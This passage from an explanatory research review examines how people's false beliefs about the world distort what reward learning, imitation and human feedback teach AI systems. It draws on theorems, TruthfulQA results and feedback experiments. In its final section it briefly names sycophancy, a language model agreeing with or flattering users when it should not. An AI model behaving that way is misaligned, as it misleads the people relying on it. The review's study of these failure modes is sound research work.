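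Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to account properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach an off-centre pad. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models of these players, starting with a near-perfect pilot and mixing in more of the imitated human policy each time. The learner located the pad more accurately as the share of the human policy increased.

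This is encouraging, but the improvement came from mixing in the correct model. Researchers trying to improve a model of people don't have the correct one, and may replace one wrong theory with another. For instance, an engineer who replaced perfect physics with the impetus theory would have moved further from how most of the students in Smith and colleagues' study caught a ball.

### Two couriers

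The opposing argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a courier can toss a parcel over a gate or carry it to the door. Carrying it is worth 0, while tossing it is worth 1 if it lands safely and −9 if it breaks. The courier never sees the tossed parcels land and believes that 90% land safely, when only 50% do.

$$\text{believed value: } 0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times(-9) = 0 \qquad \text{true value: } 0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times(-9) = -4$$

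This courier thinks tossing and carrying are equally good, so under noisy rationality the courier tosses half the parcels. A second courier, who doesn't care what happens to parcels, also tosses half. Because they behave identically, no amount of watching them at this gate would reveal which one cares about breakages.

A learner that knows half the parcels break, and assumes the couriers know it too, will conclude that tossing has an expected value of 0 for both of them. This is right only for the careless courier. The learner rules out the careful courier's true reward function because an informed person with that reward and a $\beta$ of 1.5 would toss only about one parcel in 400. A delivery robot built on the learner's conclusion would have no reason to avoid tossing, although each toss would lose 4 points on average by the careful courier's standards.

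Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that if the dynamics a learner assumes differ at all from those the person believes in, none of the three standard models of behaviour can guarantee that the inferred reward function has the right optimal policies. As in the example, behaviour depends only on the *expected* reward of an action, so shifting reward between the action's possible outcomes doesn't change behaviour as long as the average under the believed probabilities stays the same. The same shift changes the average under other probabilities.

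The same arithmetic limits how far an inferred reward function carries over to new circumstances, even if everyone's beliefs are correct. If 90% of parcels really survive at this gate, the two couriers are still indistinguishable, and a robot that learned from the couriers would be unprepared for a gate where half the parcels break.

### How small the false belief can be

A gap between 90% and 50% is large, and Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that nearly correct dynamics would lead to nearly correct policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then showed that there is no such guarantee. The courier example shows why. If $\hat p$ is the believed chance of a safe landing and $p$ is the true chance, the courier overestimates the value of a toss by

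$$(\hat p - p)\,(R_{\text{safe}} - R_{\text{broken}})$$

A smaller error in the belief does just as much harm if more depends on the outcome:

| Believed chance of a safe landing | True chance | Reward if safe | Reward if broken | Believed value of a toss | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 1 | −9 | 0 | −4 |
| 60% | 50% | 16 | −24 | 0 | −4 |
| 51% | 50% | 196 | −204 | 0 | −4 |

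Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if they rank every policy in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any pair chosen at random. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is wrong about the dynamics by any amount, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. In the worst case, the learner might do no better than picking a reward function at random.

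They also describe a case in which the inferred reward could be the exact opposite of the true one. A person crosses a floor that they believe is slippery, so they expect a step to the right to be equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so a person with either would step right. If the floor is not slippery and every step goes straight, the first reward function makes going right the best choice, while the second, with matching rewards for the other directions, makes going left the best choice.

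Assuming the wrong discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose someone values $100 next year at $95 today. They are then indifferent to a loan that pays $95 now and requires repaying $100 in a year. Because the two rewards cancel, the person behaves as they would if the loan carried no reward at all. But if the learner uses a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.95, it values the repayment at only $90 and the loan appears to be worth $5. This error grows without limit as the loan gets larger. People who misjudge compound growth appear to have the wrong discount factor, so this theorem is also relevant to the savings examples.

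The noise level is an exception. With unlimited data, a wrong noise parameter $\beta$ doesn't change how the inferred reward function ranks policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because the demonstrator's policy depends only on the reward multiplied by $\beta$. If the demonstrator is twice as reliable as the learner assumes, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, and the best policy stays the same.

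### How both results can be true

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the work of Hong and colleagues. First, Hong and colleagues measure the ordinary distance between reward parameters, which can mislead. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves a reward function a long way without changing any decision, while a very weak liking and a very weak dislike are close together but call for opposite actions. Second, they assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. Third, they do not establish when strong log-concavity holds.

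The last two objections explain most of the disagreement. Many different rewards for safe and broken parcels average to 0 under the courier's belief, and all of them predict the same behaviour. They therefore fit the demonstrations equally well, and a plot of their fit is a flat line. This makes $c$ zero and $2/c$ infinite, so Hong and colleagues' theorem gives no finite bound. Their assumptions exclude exactly the cases that Skalse and Abate use. Their experiments exclude them too, because the learner had only one number to find and every value predicted different behaviour.

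The objection about distance is weaker for those experiments because an error in the position of a landing pad means the same thing at any scale. A lander aimed slightly off the pad's centre may still land on it. But errors in the parameters of a reward function that has thousands of them, such as a neural network, have no such simple interpretation.

*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a bound that helps to connect the two sides. It concerns the whole set of reward functions that could explain an expert's behaviour, and how this set shifts when the learner's estimate of the dynamics is off. If the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, then for every reward function $r$ in the true set there is an $\hat r$ in the learner's set with

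$$|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)| \;\le\; \gamma\sum_{s'}\big|V(s')\,\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big|$$

where $P$ and $\hat P$ are the true and estimated dynamics. So the set of candidates moves only a little when the dynamics are a little wrong, which supports the hopeful side. But the bound promises only that a good candidate exists. The set may also contain terrible ones, and behaviour alone gives the learner no reason to prefer the good one.

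Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the bad cases. If a developer knows that a broken parcel can't be more than 10 points worse than a safe one, an error of 1 percentage point in the courier's belief shifts the value of a toss by at most 0.1. A developer could plausibly know such a limit for parcels, but this is less plausible for driving or medicine, where the difference between success and failure can be enormous compared with the usual differences between actions, and a small error about the chance of a rare disaster could matter a great deal.

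### Fitting the noise level to real people

Since a full model of someone's beliefs is hard to build, a developer might settle for measuring how unreliable the person is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They told the demonstrator what to aim for in a few practice tasks, found the rationality level $\beta$ that best explained their behaviour, and used it to infer an unknown reward in a new task. They compared this with setting $\beta$ to 1, as is common.

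If $\beta$ is too high, the learner treats a slip as strong evidence. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability the learner's model assigns to a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. Setting $\beta$ too low mainly makes the learner more cautious, so they advise erring on the low side. This is compatible with the theorem that a wrong noise level is harmless, because that theorem assumes unlimited data and lets the rewards grow or shrink to compensate, while Ghosal and colleagues' learner had five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards.

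In the thermostat example, the misconception still leads to the wrong conclusion when $\beta$ is 0.5 instead of 1.5, but it takes longer. After three evenings of seeing the dial at 28, the probability of "wants 20" is 31% rather than 0.1%, but after ten evenings it falls to 0.04%.

Calibrating $\beta$ would do better in this case. If the developer asked the valve theorist to bring the room to 20 degrees, the person would usually set the dial to 28, which is the worse choice. The best-fitting $\beta$ would then be 0, so the learner would ignore the dial and keep its original 90% probability for "wants 20". That is right here, but the learner would also keep it for a valve theorist who really wanted 28.

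Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting $\beta$ improved the inferred rewards for demonstrators who paid too little attention to the future, and for those who cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimism, the only one of the three biases that is a false belief about the dynamics. Their optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes:

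$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a) \;\propto\; T(s'\mid s,a)\; e^{\tau\,[\,r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\,]}$$

For example, when $\tau = 1$ and two outcomes are equally likely, a person believes that the one worth 1 point more has a 73% chance of happening. The learner's results got worse as $\tau$ moved away from zero towards either optimism or pessimism, whether or not the learner had fitted $\beta$.

This failure had two causes. First, the best $\beta$ for an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so a value measured in practice tasks didn't carry over to a new task. Second, when the bias was extreme, noisy rationality fitted the behaviour about equally badly for every reward the learner tried, so the learner had little basis for choosing among them. A learner that knew the exact form of the bias did much better, which suggests that the demonstrations still contained usable information about the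 reward.

In a study with seven people, fitting $\beta$ improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which participants gave using deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons between two paths, which people judged almost perfectly. Fitting $\beta$ helped especially when the system could choose which type of feedback to request, because it could avoid demonstrations from people who were bad at giving them. But slippery controls mostly produce scattered errors, which are the kind $\beta$ is designed for. The study did not test whether fitting $\beta$ helps with people who share a stable false belief.

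### When the learner is the one who is wrong

In all of these calculations, the error in the inferred reward depends on the difference between the dynamics the person believes in and those the learner assumes. The learner can therefore infer the right reward from a false assumption. If it assumed the valve theory, it would correctly infer that a valve theorist who sets the dial to 28 and later turns it down wants the room at 20, although it would then run the furnace badly. Conversely, a learner with a poor model of the world can infer the wrong reward from a person whose beliefs are accurate.

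*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a learner in that position, which learns from people's comparisons but cannot observe part of the situation. A heating controller, for example, might measure the air temperature but have to estimate the walls' temperature using an imperfect model of how they heat up. If residents say that one evening was more comfortable than another, and the controller is wrong about the walls, it will attribute the difference in comfort to something else.

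Zolnouri and Cayci's limit on the error in the inferred reward has three parts. The first comes from having a finite number of comparisons and is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. The second comes from the learner's faulty model, and the third from a technical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons do not directly reduce the second or third part. With the adjustment they recommend, both are roughly proportional to the square root of the average error in the learner's estimates of the hidden state, so halving them requires cutting that error to about a quarter.

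The result also requires the hidden state to depend only weakly on its distant past, so that errors in the estimates level off instead of building up. Walls that hold heat for days might not meet this condition. Because the result is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that the real error ever stops falling. Zolnouri and Cayci simulated people who judged correctly and a learner that worked from distorted estimates, using between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. More comparisons reduced the learner's error, but for the same number of comparisons, worse estimates generally led to a less accurate reward.

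## What imitation copies from a mistaken demonstrator

Imitation learning infers no reward function, so it can't infer a wrong one. Its most direct form, *behaviour cloning*, adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The demonstrator's forecasts shaped every action $a_i$, but this sum does not include them. For example, a recording of the printer worker contains the taps but not the belief behind them. With enough data, the robot taps as often as the worker did, 95% of the time. It will keep doing so however often the printer starts without a tap, because it never learned a prediction that those starts could contradict.

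Imitating a mistaken demonstrator does limited damage. A robot that imitates the demonstrator taps about once per job, while a robot that has inferred a 3-point reward for tapping has reason to tap indefinitely. As long as conditions stay the same, a perfect copy does exactly as well as the demonstrator.

But people often compensate for their own mistakes using information that the learner lacks, so copying their actions can fail when conditions change. Suppose the valve theorist comes home, turns the dial up to 28, and turns it back down once the room feels warm, usually after an hour. A controller that can read the clock but not the temperature learns to wait an hour. This works on most evenings, when the room starts at 10 degrees. On a mild evening the room starts at 15, reaches 20 in half an hour, and is at about 25 when the controller turns the dial down. Someone with the correct theory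 would have set the dial to 20 and left it there, and a copy of that routine would work on both evenings.

Imitation also copies needless detours. An operator who wrongly expects a loaded robot arm to swing outwards will steer it wide of a shelf, and a robot trained on that demonstration will take the same detour.

### What success filters out

Discarding failed demonstrations removes some of these errors. Suppose a share $m$ of the demonstrations contains a mistaken action. If those succeed at rate $q_m$ and the others at rate $q_c$, the share after filtering is

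$$m' = \frac{m\,q_m}{m\,q_m + (1-m)\,q_c}$$

The table applies this to three earlier examples, assuming that carried parcels always arrive safely and that 80% of people put the bucket in the wrong place.

| Mistaken action | Share before filtering | Success with it | Success without it | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the bucket where impetus theory predicts | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
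| Tossing a parcel over the gate | 50% | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| Tapping the printer | 95% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Keeping only the recordings in which the printer starts doesn't remove the tap, because the printer fails to start one time in ten with or without it. Deducting a point for tapping would help. A successful start would then score 9 points with a tap and 10 without, so a developer who kept only the best 4% of recordings would keep none that contained a tap. But this works only if the developer thought to deduct the point and the worker sometimes forgot to tap.

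In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward, so it doesn't depend on the worker's lapses. A robot that tried both ways would find that it averaged 8 points with the tap and 9 without. Such trials do little harm when the product is a label, but a hospital would be much less willing to let a machine omit a step that its surgeons believe in.

Both methods can miss delayed harm. In the beer game, for example, the surplus from a duplicate order arrives about a month later. If the developer scores each order by the costs of the next three weeks, the extra order seems to cost nothing. Scoring the whole game would include the surplus, but the score would also reflect dozens of orders by four players, making it hard to tell which orders caused the surplus.

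Roboticists have developed more refined filters. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) scored demonstrations on optimality and on feasibility, since a demonstrator's dynamics may differ from the learner's. Giving more weight to useful demonstrations improved the learned policies in four simulated environments and on a real robot.

*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to novices. Most imitation methods assume an expert who understands the robot's shape and limits, but here beginners demonstrate with a hand-mounted device and may make movements that the robot can't. The method estimates feasibility with two models of the robot: an inverse model infers the command that would produce a movement, and a forward model predicts what a command will do. This estimate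 guides both the demonstrator and the training of the policy. The method addresses false beliefs about what the robot can do, but it wouldn't catch the printer tap, which the robot can easily perform.

### Operators who are still learning

People who steer a robot directly can't record a movement it is unable to make, but they may misjudge how it responds. Their beliefs also change with practice. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, give the example of a beginner who underestimates a robot's inertia until it lags behind a command. In slightly different symbols, their model is

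$$P(u_t \mid x_t) \propto e^{Q(x_t,u_t;\,b_t)}, \qquad b_{t+1} = f(b_0,\, x_{0:t+1},\, u_{0:t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $u_t$ is the person's command, and $b_t$ is what the person currently believes about the robot. The first equation is noisy rationality with beliefs that change over time. In the second, $f$ describes how people revise those beliefs as they watch what happens. Tian and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate $f$ from recordings of 12 people learning to steer a robot arm, rather than assuming that people revise their beliefs rationally.

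Demonstrators who correct a misconception as they practise are a problem for behaviour cloning because the same person acts differently in the same state from one attempt to the next. Suppose a robot arm needs 30 centimetres to stop, and a beginner starts braking 10 centimetres from the target on the first attempt, 20 on the second and 30 on the third. A policy trained on all three to minimise squared error will brake at the average, 20 centimetres, and overshoot, even though the beginner had learned the right distance by the end. Dropping the first two recordings would fix this, but a developer who has pooled recordings from many beginners may not know which came first.

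Another option is to correct the operator. In a second study by Tian and colleagues, 10 people used finger gestures in front of a webcam to steer an arm around four targets, while software made the arm drift in one direction. In one condition, the robot added its own commands to the person's to teach them about the drift, which it exaggerated at first. People's commands were significantly closer to the ideal ones with this teaching than when they practised alone (p = 0.001). The participants all had technical backgrounds and gave only three one-minute demonstrations in each condition. The researchers inferred people's understanding from their commands, without a direct measure of belief. They did not test how much better a robot would become if it learned from the taught operators.

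### Human text as a body of demonstrations

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate text, written mostly by people, by predicting the next word. The text so far is the state, and the next word is the action. The writer's beliefs about the world helped determine that word.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls false answers that are likely in a model's training text *imitative falsehoods*. It contrasts them with errors that come from failing to learn, as when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, got 1241 × 123 wrong because it hadn't learned multiplication properly. A better imitator would make fewer errors of that kind, but it might also be more likely to repeat popular misconceptions. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven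 years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 817 questions, in 38 categories, that they expected some people to answer falsely. Many involve misconceptions about causes, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack, while others concern law or conspiracy theories. They tested an initial set on the largest GPT-3 model and kept the 437 questions it didn't consistently get right, then wrote 380 more without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" was acceptable.

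The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within most families of models, the largest did worst. Choosing questions that GPT-3 got wrong probably exaggerated its failures, but larger models from other families also did worse than smaller ones. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, so the wording alone doesn't explain the pattern.

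That pattern has since disappeared. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with two answers per question. Scores also seem to rise with size among models that have had only the first, imitative stage of training. But models with further training do much better than equally capable models without it, which suggests that the later stages remove many of the errors that imitation leaves. *What Is TruthfulQA?*, a glossary page from the software vendor FutureAGI, puts leading models above 85% on an older multiple-choice version in May 2026.

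A high score on the benchmark does not necessarily mean that a model has no misconceptions. *Judging by the Cover*, a paper from September 2026, shows that without seeing the question, a simple classifier can pick the true answer 68.9% of the time on the two-answer version. It uses six features of style, such as length and hedging. The most useful feature is negation, which opens 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of the original 790 and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, close to chance. The ranking of models stayed much the same, so the original benchmark may still show which models are better even if it overstates how good they are.

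Smaller tests suggest that some popular errors remain. *TriEval* (2026) put 30 of the questions to small models, which got between 40% and 83% right and most often missed those about widely repeated myths. *MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions about misconceptions in medical imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all missed the same question, and Llama 3.3 70B missed that question and one other. These four models may have learned the same error from similar text, but a badly written question would also explain the shared mistake.

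### Holding an error and being able to state it

The internet contains corrections as well as myths, and a good imitator learns to produce both. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each of 50 popular beliefs about psychology was true, including the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. The models endorsed between 8% and 24% of the beliefs, compared with 51% and 63% in two sets of human answers. All 50 were myths, so a model that tended to answer "false" regardless of the statement would also have done well.

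The researchers then had a language model write a passage defending or debunking each myth, and repeated the question with the passage attached.

| Model | Myths endorsed when asked directly | With a passage defending the myth | With a passage debunking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% | 0% |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 65% | 0% |

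Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers depended so much on the passage that it would be misleading to say it either believed or disbelieved most of these myths. A model holds an error more firmly if it repeats the error however the question is worded, and relies on it in tasks that don't mention it. A model that can recite the correction may still hold the error. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of health questions that rest on false assumptions, GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but also accommodated it in 73%, which means that many of its answers did both.

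Imitation can also instil something like a belief that the training examples never state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on reactions written from one of six beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or lovable. They then tested the models on other matters, including how they would cope with a situation and how they would explain it. Each question offered one reply for each belief, so a model with no leaning would choose the reply matching its trained belief 16.7% of the time. The trained models chose it 31% to 41% of the time.

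The effect went beyond a general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies, and training on neutral replies did not reproduce it. It also extended to unrelated tasks. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable replied "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone with the opposite belief.

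These were beliefs about the self, and nobody has shown that a model would learn the valve theory from a record of thermostat settings. But a language model, unlike a printer robot trained from scratch, has already been trained on a lot of text about how beliefs and reactions go together. If the same thing happens with beliefs about physical systems, a language model that imitates a mistaken person could make related mistakes in situations nobody demonstrated.

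### Human-like errors in trained models

Researchers can also use psychologists' tasks to look for inherited misconceptions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of patients in which recovery was equally likely with or without a treatment. The models rated the treatment from 0 (no effect) to 100, with 50 labelled "quite effective". The median ratings were 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never gave the correct answer of 0, and Gemini gave it 20.5% of the time.

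The models rated invented medicines no lower than real ones, so they weren't just repeating claims about familiar drugs. But they may have avoided the end of the scale, and Carro and colleagues didn't test people for comparison or ask the models to reason step by step. All three models are also old. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that large, advanced models often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs, although their answers become more human-like in tasks about preferences.

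A model can do poorly at intuitive physics without having learned a human misconception. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) tested whether models that combine language and vision could tell physically plausible videos from implausible ones, which people did with 80% accuracy. The models struggled. The part that processes images often registered the difference, but the language part failed to use it, which is a different problem from holding a false theory of motion.

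Conversely, a model can make human-like errors without copying people. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting parts of videos. Its errors on a physics test correlated highly with people's, although it had learned from video footage rather than from anyone's explanations. Some scenes may be hard for any observer. Matching errors are therefore weak evidence that a model inherited them from people, unless changing the human data also changes the model's errors, as it did in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

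Stock-and-flow tasks show most clearly how quickly models have changed. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) had five models play the beer game. With all five, orders varied more the further up the supply chain they were placed, as they do with human players. Letting the players see information about their partners reduced the swings. *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, a 2026 pilot study, reports that ChatGPT agents controlled a simulated production line better than people did, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule.

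*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with more than 100 students who had played the beer game under the same conditions. Older models had about twice the students' costs. With no special preparation, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small model trained to reason, had costs 77% lower.

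Even Qwen-3 4B sometimes ordered erratically. Long and colleagues had it make each decision 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, which should have removed random slips, but its orders were no more consistent from game to game. They attribute this to systematic errors, including the neglect of beer already on the way, which Sterman also found in human players. Reinforcement learning that rewarded low costs across the whole supply chain worked much better. In a simulation, such training can account for surplus beer that would take a month to reach a real warehouse.

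## Experiments on how beliefs change people's feedback

People's feedback depends on what they expect to happen, so a false belief about the dynamics should distort it as it distorts demonstrations. Researchers had mostly assumed this until Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested it with a randomised trial in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*.

### Routes past a cliff

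The trial's 211 participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf, across a small grid dotted with holes. They all had the same goal, which was for Elfie to reach a cookie without falling. Each participant read one of two randomly assigned messages. One said the ground was stable, so walking along a cliff edge was completely safe. The other said the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Neither message recommended a route. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so nothing that happened during the games could correct their beliefs.

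The best route depends heavily on whether the person believes the ground is slippery. In the researchers' calculations, each step loses 1 point and a fall loses 100. On slippery ground, Elfie has a one-in-three chance of sliding off from any tile next to a hole. Crossing one such tile therefore loses about 33 points on average, so a person who believes the ground is slippery should accept a long detour to avoid it. If the ground is actually stable, a learner that assumes the person knows this has to attribute the detour to a dislike of edges or a preference for longer routes.

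Participants gave three kinds of feedback, each on five maps. They chose between two routes, corrected a planned route by dragging points on it, and interrupted a plan by placing obstacles that forced Elfie to plan again from there. The researchers scored how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground as opposed to stable ground.

Between reading the message and playing these games, participants also rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. They had rated the same kind of route and drawn one of their own before reading the message, which let the researchers adjust for how cautious each person already was.

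### How much of the effect went through the belief

If people who read the "slippery" message choose safer routes, they may have reasons besides a changed belief. Some may guess what the researchers hope to see, and a warning in capital letters may make people nervous. *Mediation analysis* splits the message's effect into an indirect part, which goes through the belief, and a direct part, which does not.

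The analysis estimates how much the message changes the belief. It then compares people who read the same message but hold different beliefs, to estimate how much feedback changes with belief. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect. On maps that pictured dry grass, the "stable" message lowered the perceived risk of slipping by 1.326 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived risk went with routes that were 0.448 standard deviations more cautious:

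$$-1.326 \times 0.448 \approx -0.59$$

The researchers ran the same analysis for participants whose maps pictured ice and snow.

| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "stable" message on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in caution for each unit of perceived risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect of the message, through the belief | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
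| Direct effect of the message | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Both intervals exclude zero, so the message changed feedback partly by changing what people believed about the ground. This change in belief accounts for 56% of the total effect (direct plus indirect) on grass and 33% on ice.

The true share could be larger, because a single five-point question measures a belief crudely, and any of the belief's influence that it doesn't capture counts towards the direct effect. The share could also be smaller, because the researchers randomised the message and not the belief. A cautious temperament that the earlier questions did not measure could lead someone both to rate the edge as dangerous and to choose a long way round, which would exaggerate the indirect effect.

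Comparisons, corrections and stop interventions all showed the same pattern, with no statistically significant difference between them. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that a developer could not avoid the problem just by switching from one kind of feedback to another. That conclusion is reasonable for these three games, but the trial could have missed modest differences, since even the gap between −0.593 and −0.327 was not significant. All three games also showed routes on the same kind of map, seen from above, so they differed much less than the tasks given to people who caught a ball well but drew its path badly.

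The trial shows that beliefs affect feedback, but it does not show how real misconceptions affect it. Participants had held their beliefs for only a few minutes, and it was reasonable for them to trust the message a researcher gave them. The two messages also differed greatly, whereas real misconceptions can be subtler. About four fifths of the participants were undergraduates, nearly all from one university, and a grid world is much simpler than a road or a kitchen. Outside the experiment, people can often watch what happens and change their minds, although a rater who never lets Elfie near an edge will not discover that the edge is safe. The researchers did not train a reward learner on the feedback, so the trial gives no estimate of how wrong an inferred reward would be.

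### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Someone who understands the ground perfectly still has to predict how well the agent will walk on it. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better if the car steers precisely, and much worse if it sometimes drifts. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people compare two recordings by imagining the policy that the agent will follow after training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns to produce behaviour that people rate highly.) In slightly different symbols, a rater prefers recording 1 to recording 2 with probability

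$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta \hat G_1}}{e^{\beta \hat G_1} + e^{\beta \hat G_2}}, \qquad \hat G = \sum_t \gamma^t \hat A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\hat A$, the *advantage*, is how much better an action is than what the imagined policy would typically achieve from the same state. This is noisy rationality again, with a possible false belief about the agent inside $\hat A$.

Their theorem limits the damage from such a belief. The reference point is an ideal rater, whose preferences lead to the best policy that training can produce from a given set of comparisons. Suppose a real rater's estimate of one action's value in one state differs from the ideal rater's by $\delta$. The trained policy's expected total reward then falls by at most

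$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.9, an error of $\delta = 1$ point can lose the agent at most 10 points. The error matters only if it makes a worse action look best, which can happen only when the two actions' ideal values are less than $\delta$ apart. Each wrong choice therefore loses less than $\delta$, and in the worst case the agent faces that choice at every step. If the agent rarely reaches the state where the error occurs, the loss is much smaller.

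The proof assumes that raters make no accidental errors and that the policy stores a separate action for each state. A neural network doesn't store actions separately, so a wrong preference about one state can affect its behaviour in others. Nobody can determine the ideal belief in advance either, because its definition depends on the outcome of training.

In a less restricted test, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with two cliffs. The agent acted at random some fraction of the time, and simulated raters gave preferences based on their beliefs about that fraction. The table shows the trained agent's average total reward.

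| Raters think the agent acts at random | Agent never does | 10% of the time | 30% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% of the time | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% of the time | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% of the time | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate raters produced the best agent in three of the four columns. In the fourth, the agent that acted at random 10% of the time did twice as well with raters who thought it was perfect as with raters who judged it accurately. Underrating a good agent was also surprisingly harmful. Raters who thought a perfect agent was slightly clumsy cut its reward by more than half, while raters who thought the clumsiest agent was perfect lowered its reward by only about 1 point. A different grid could give a different pattern, but these results don't support a simple rule that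 raters should underrate an agent when in doubt.

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. For example, the car might overtake a slow vehicle in one video and stay behind it in the other.

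People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covers 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many failed checks on attention and data quality. It includes only answers given with extremely high confidence.

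Participants who saw the crash also wrote more critically about the car's skills, according to ratings by GPT-4. This suggests that the video changed their beliefs about the car. But seeing a crash can also make people think more about road danger in general, which would make their choices more cautious without changing their opinion of this car. The researchers measured the effects on beliefs and preferences separately and did not use mediation analysis to connect them.

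People's existing attitudes also seem to matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels suggested by an AI. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Those with a less favourable view were more accurate overall, but they also changed more correct labels. The study did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the annotators could explain the difference.

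### Raters who prefer a false answer

A misconception could directly affect the feedback people give a language model. Someone who holds the valve theory of thermostats, for example, would think a chatbot's correct explanation of a thermostat was mistaken. Most of the relevant research concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it should not.

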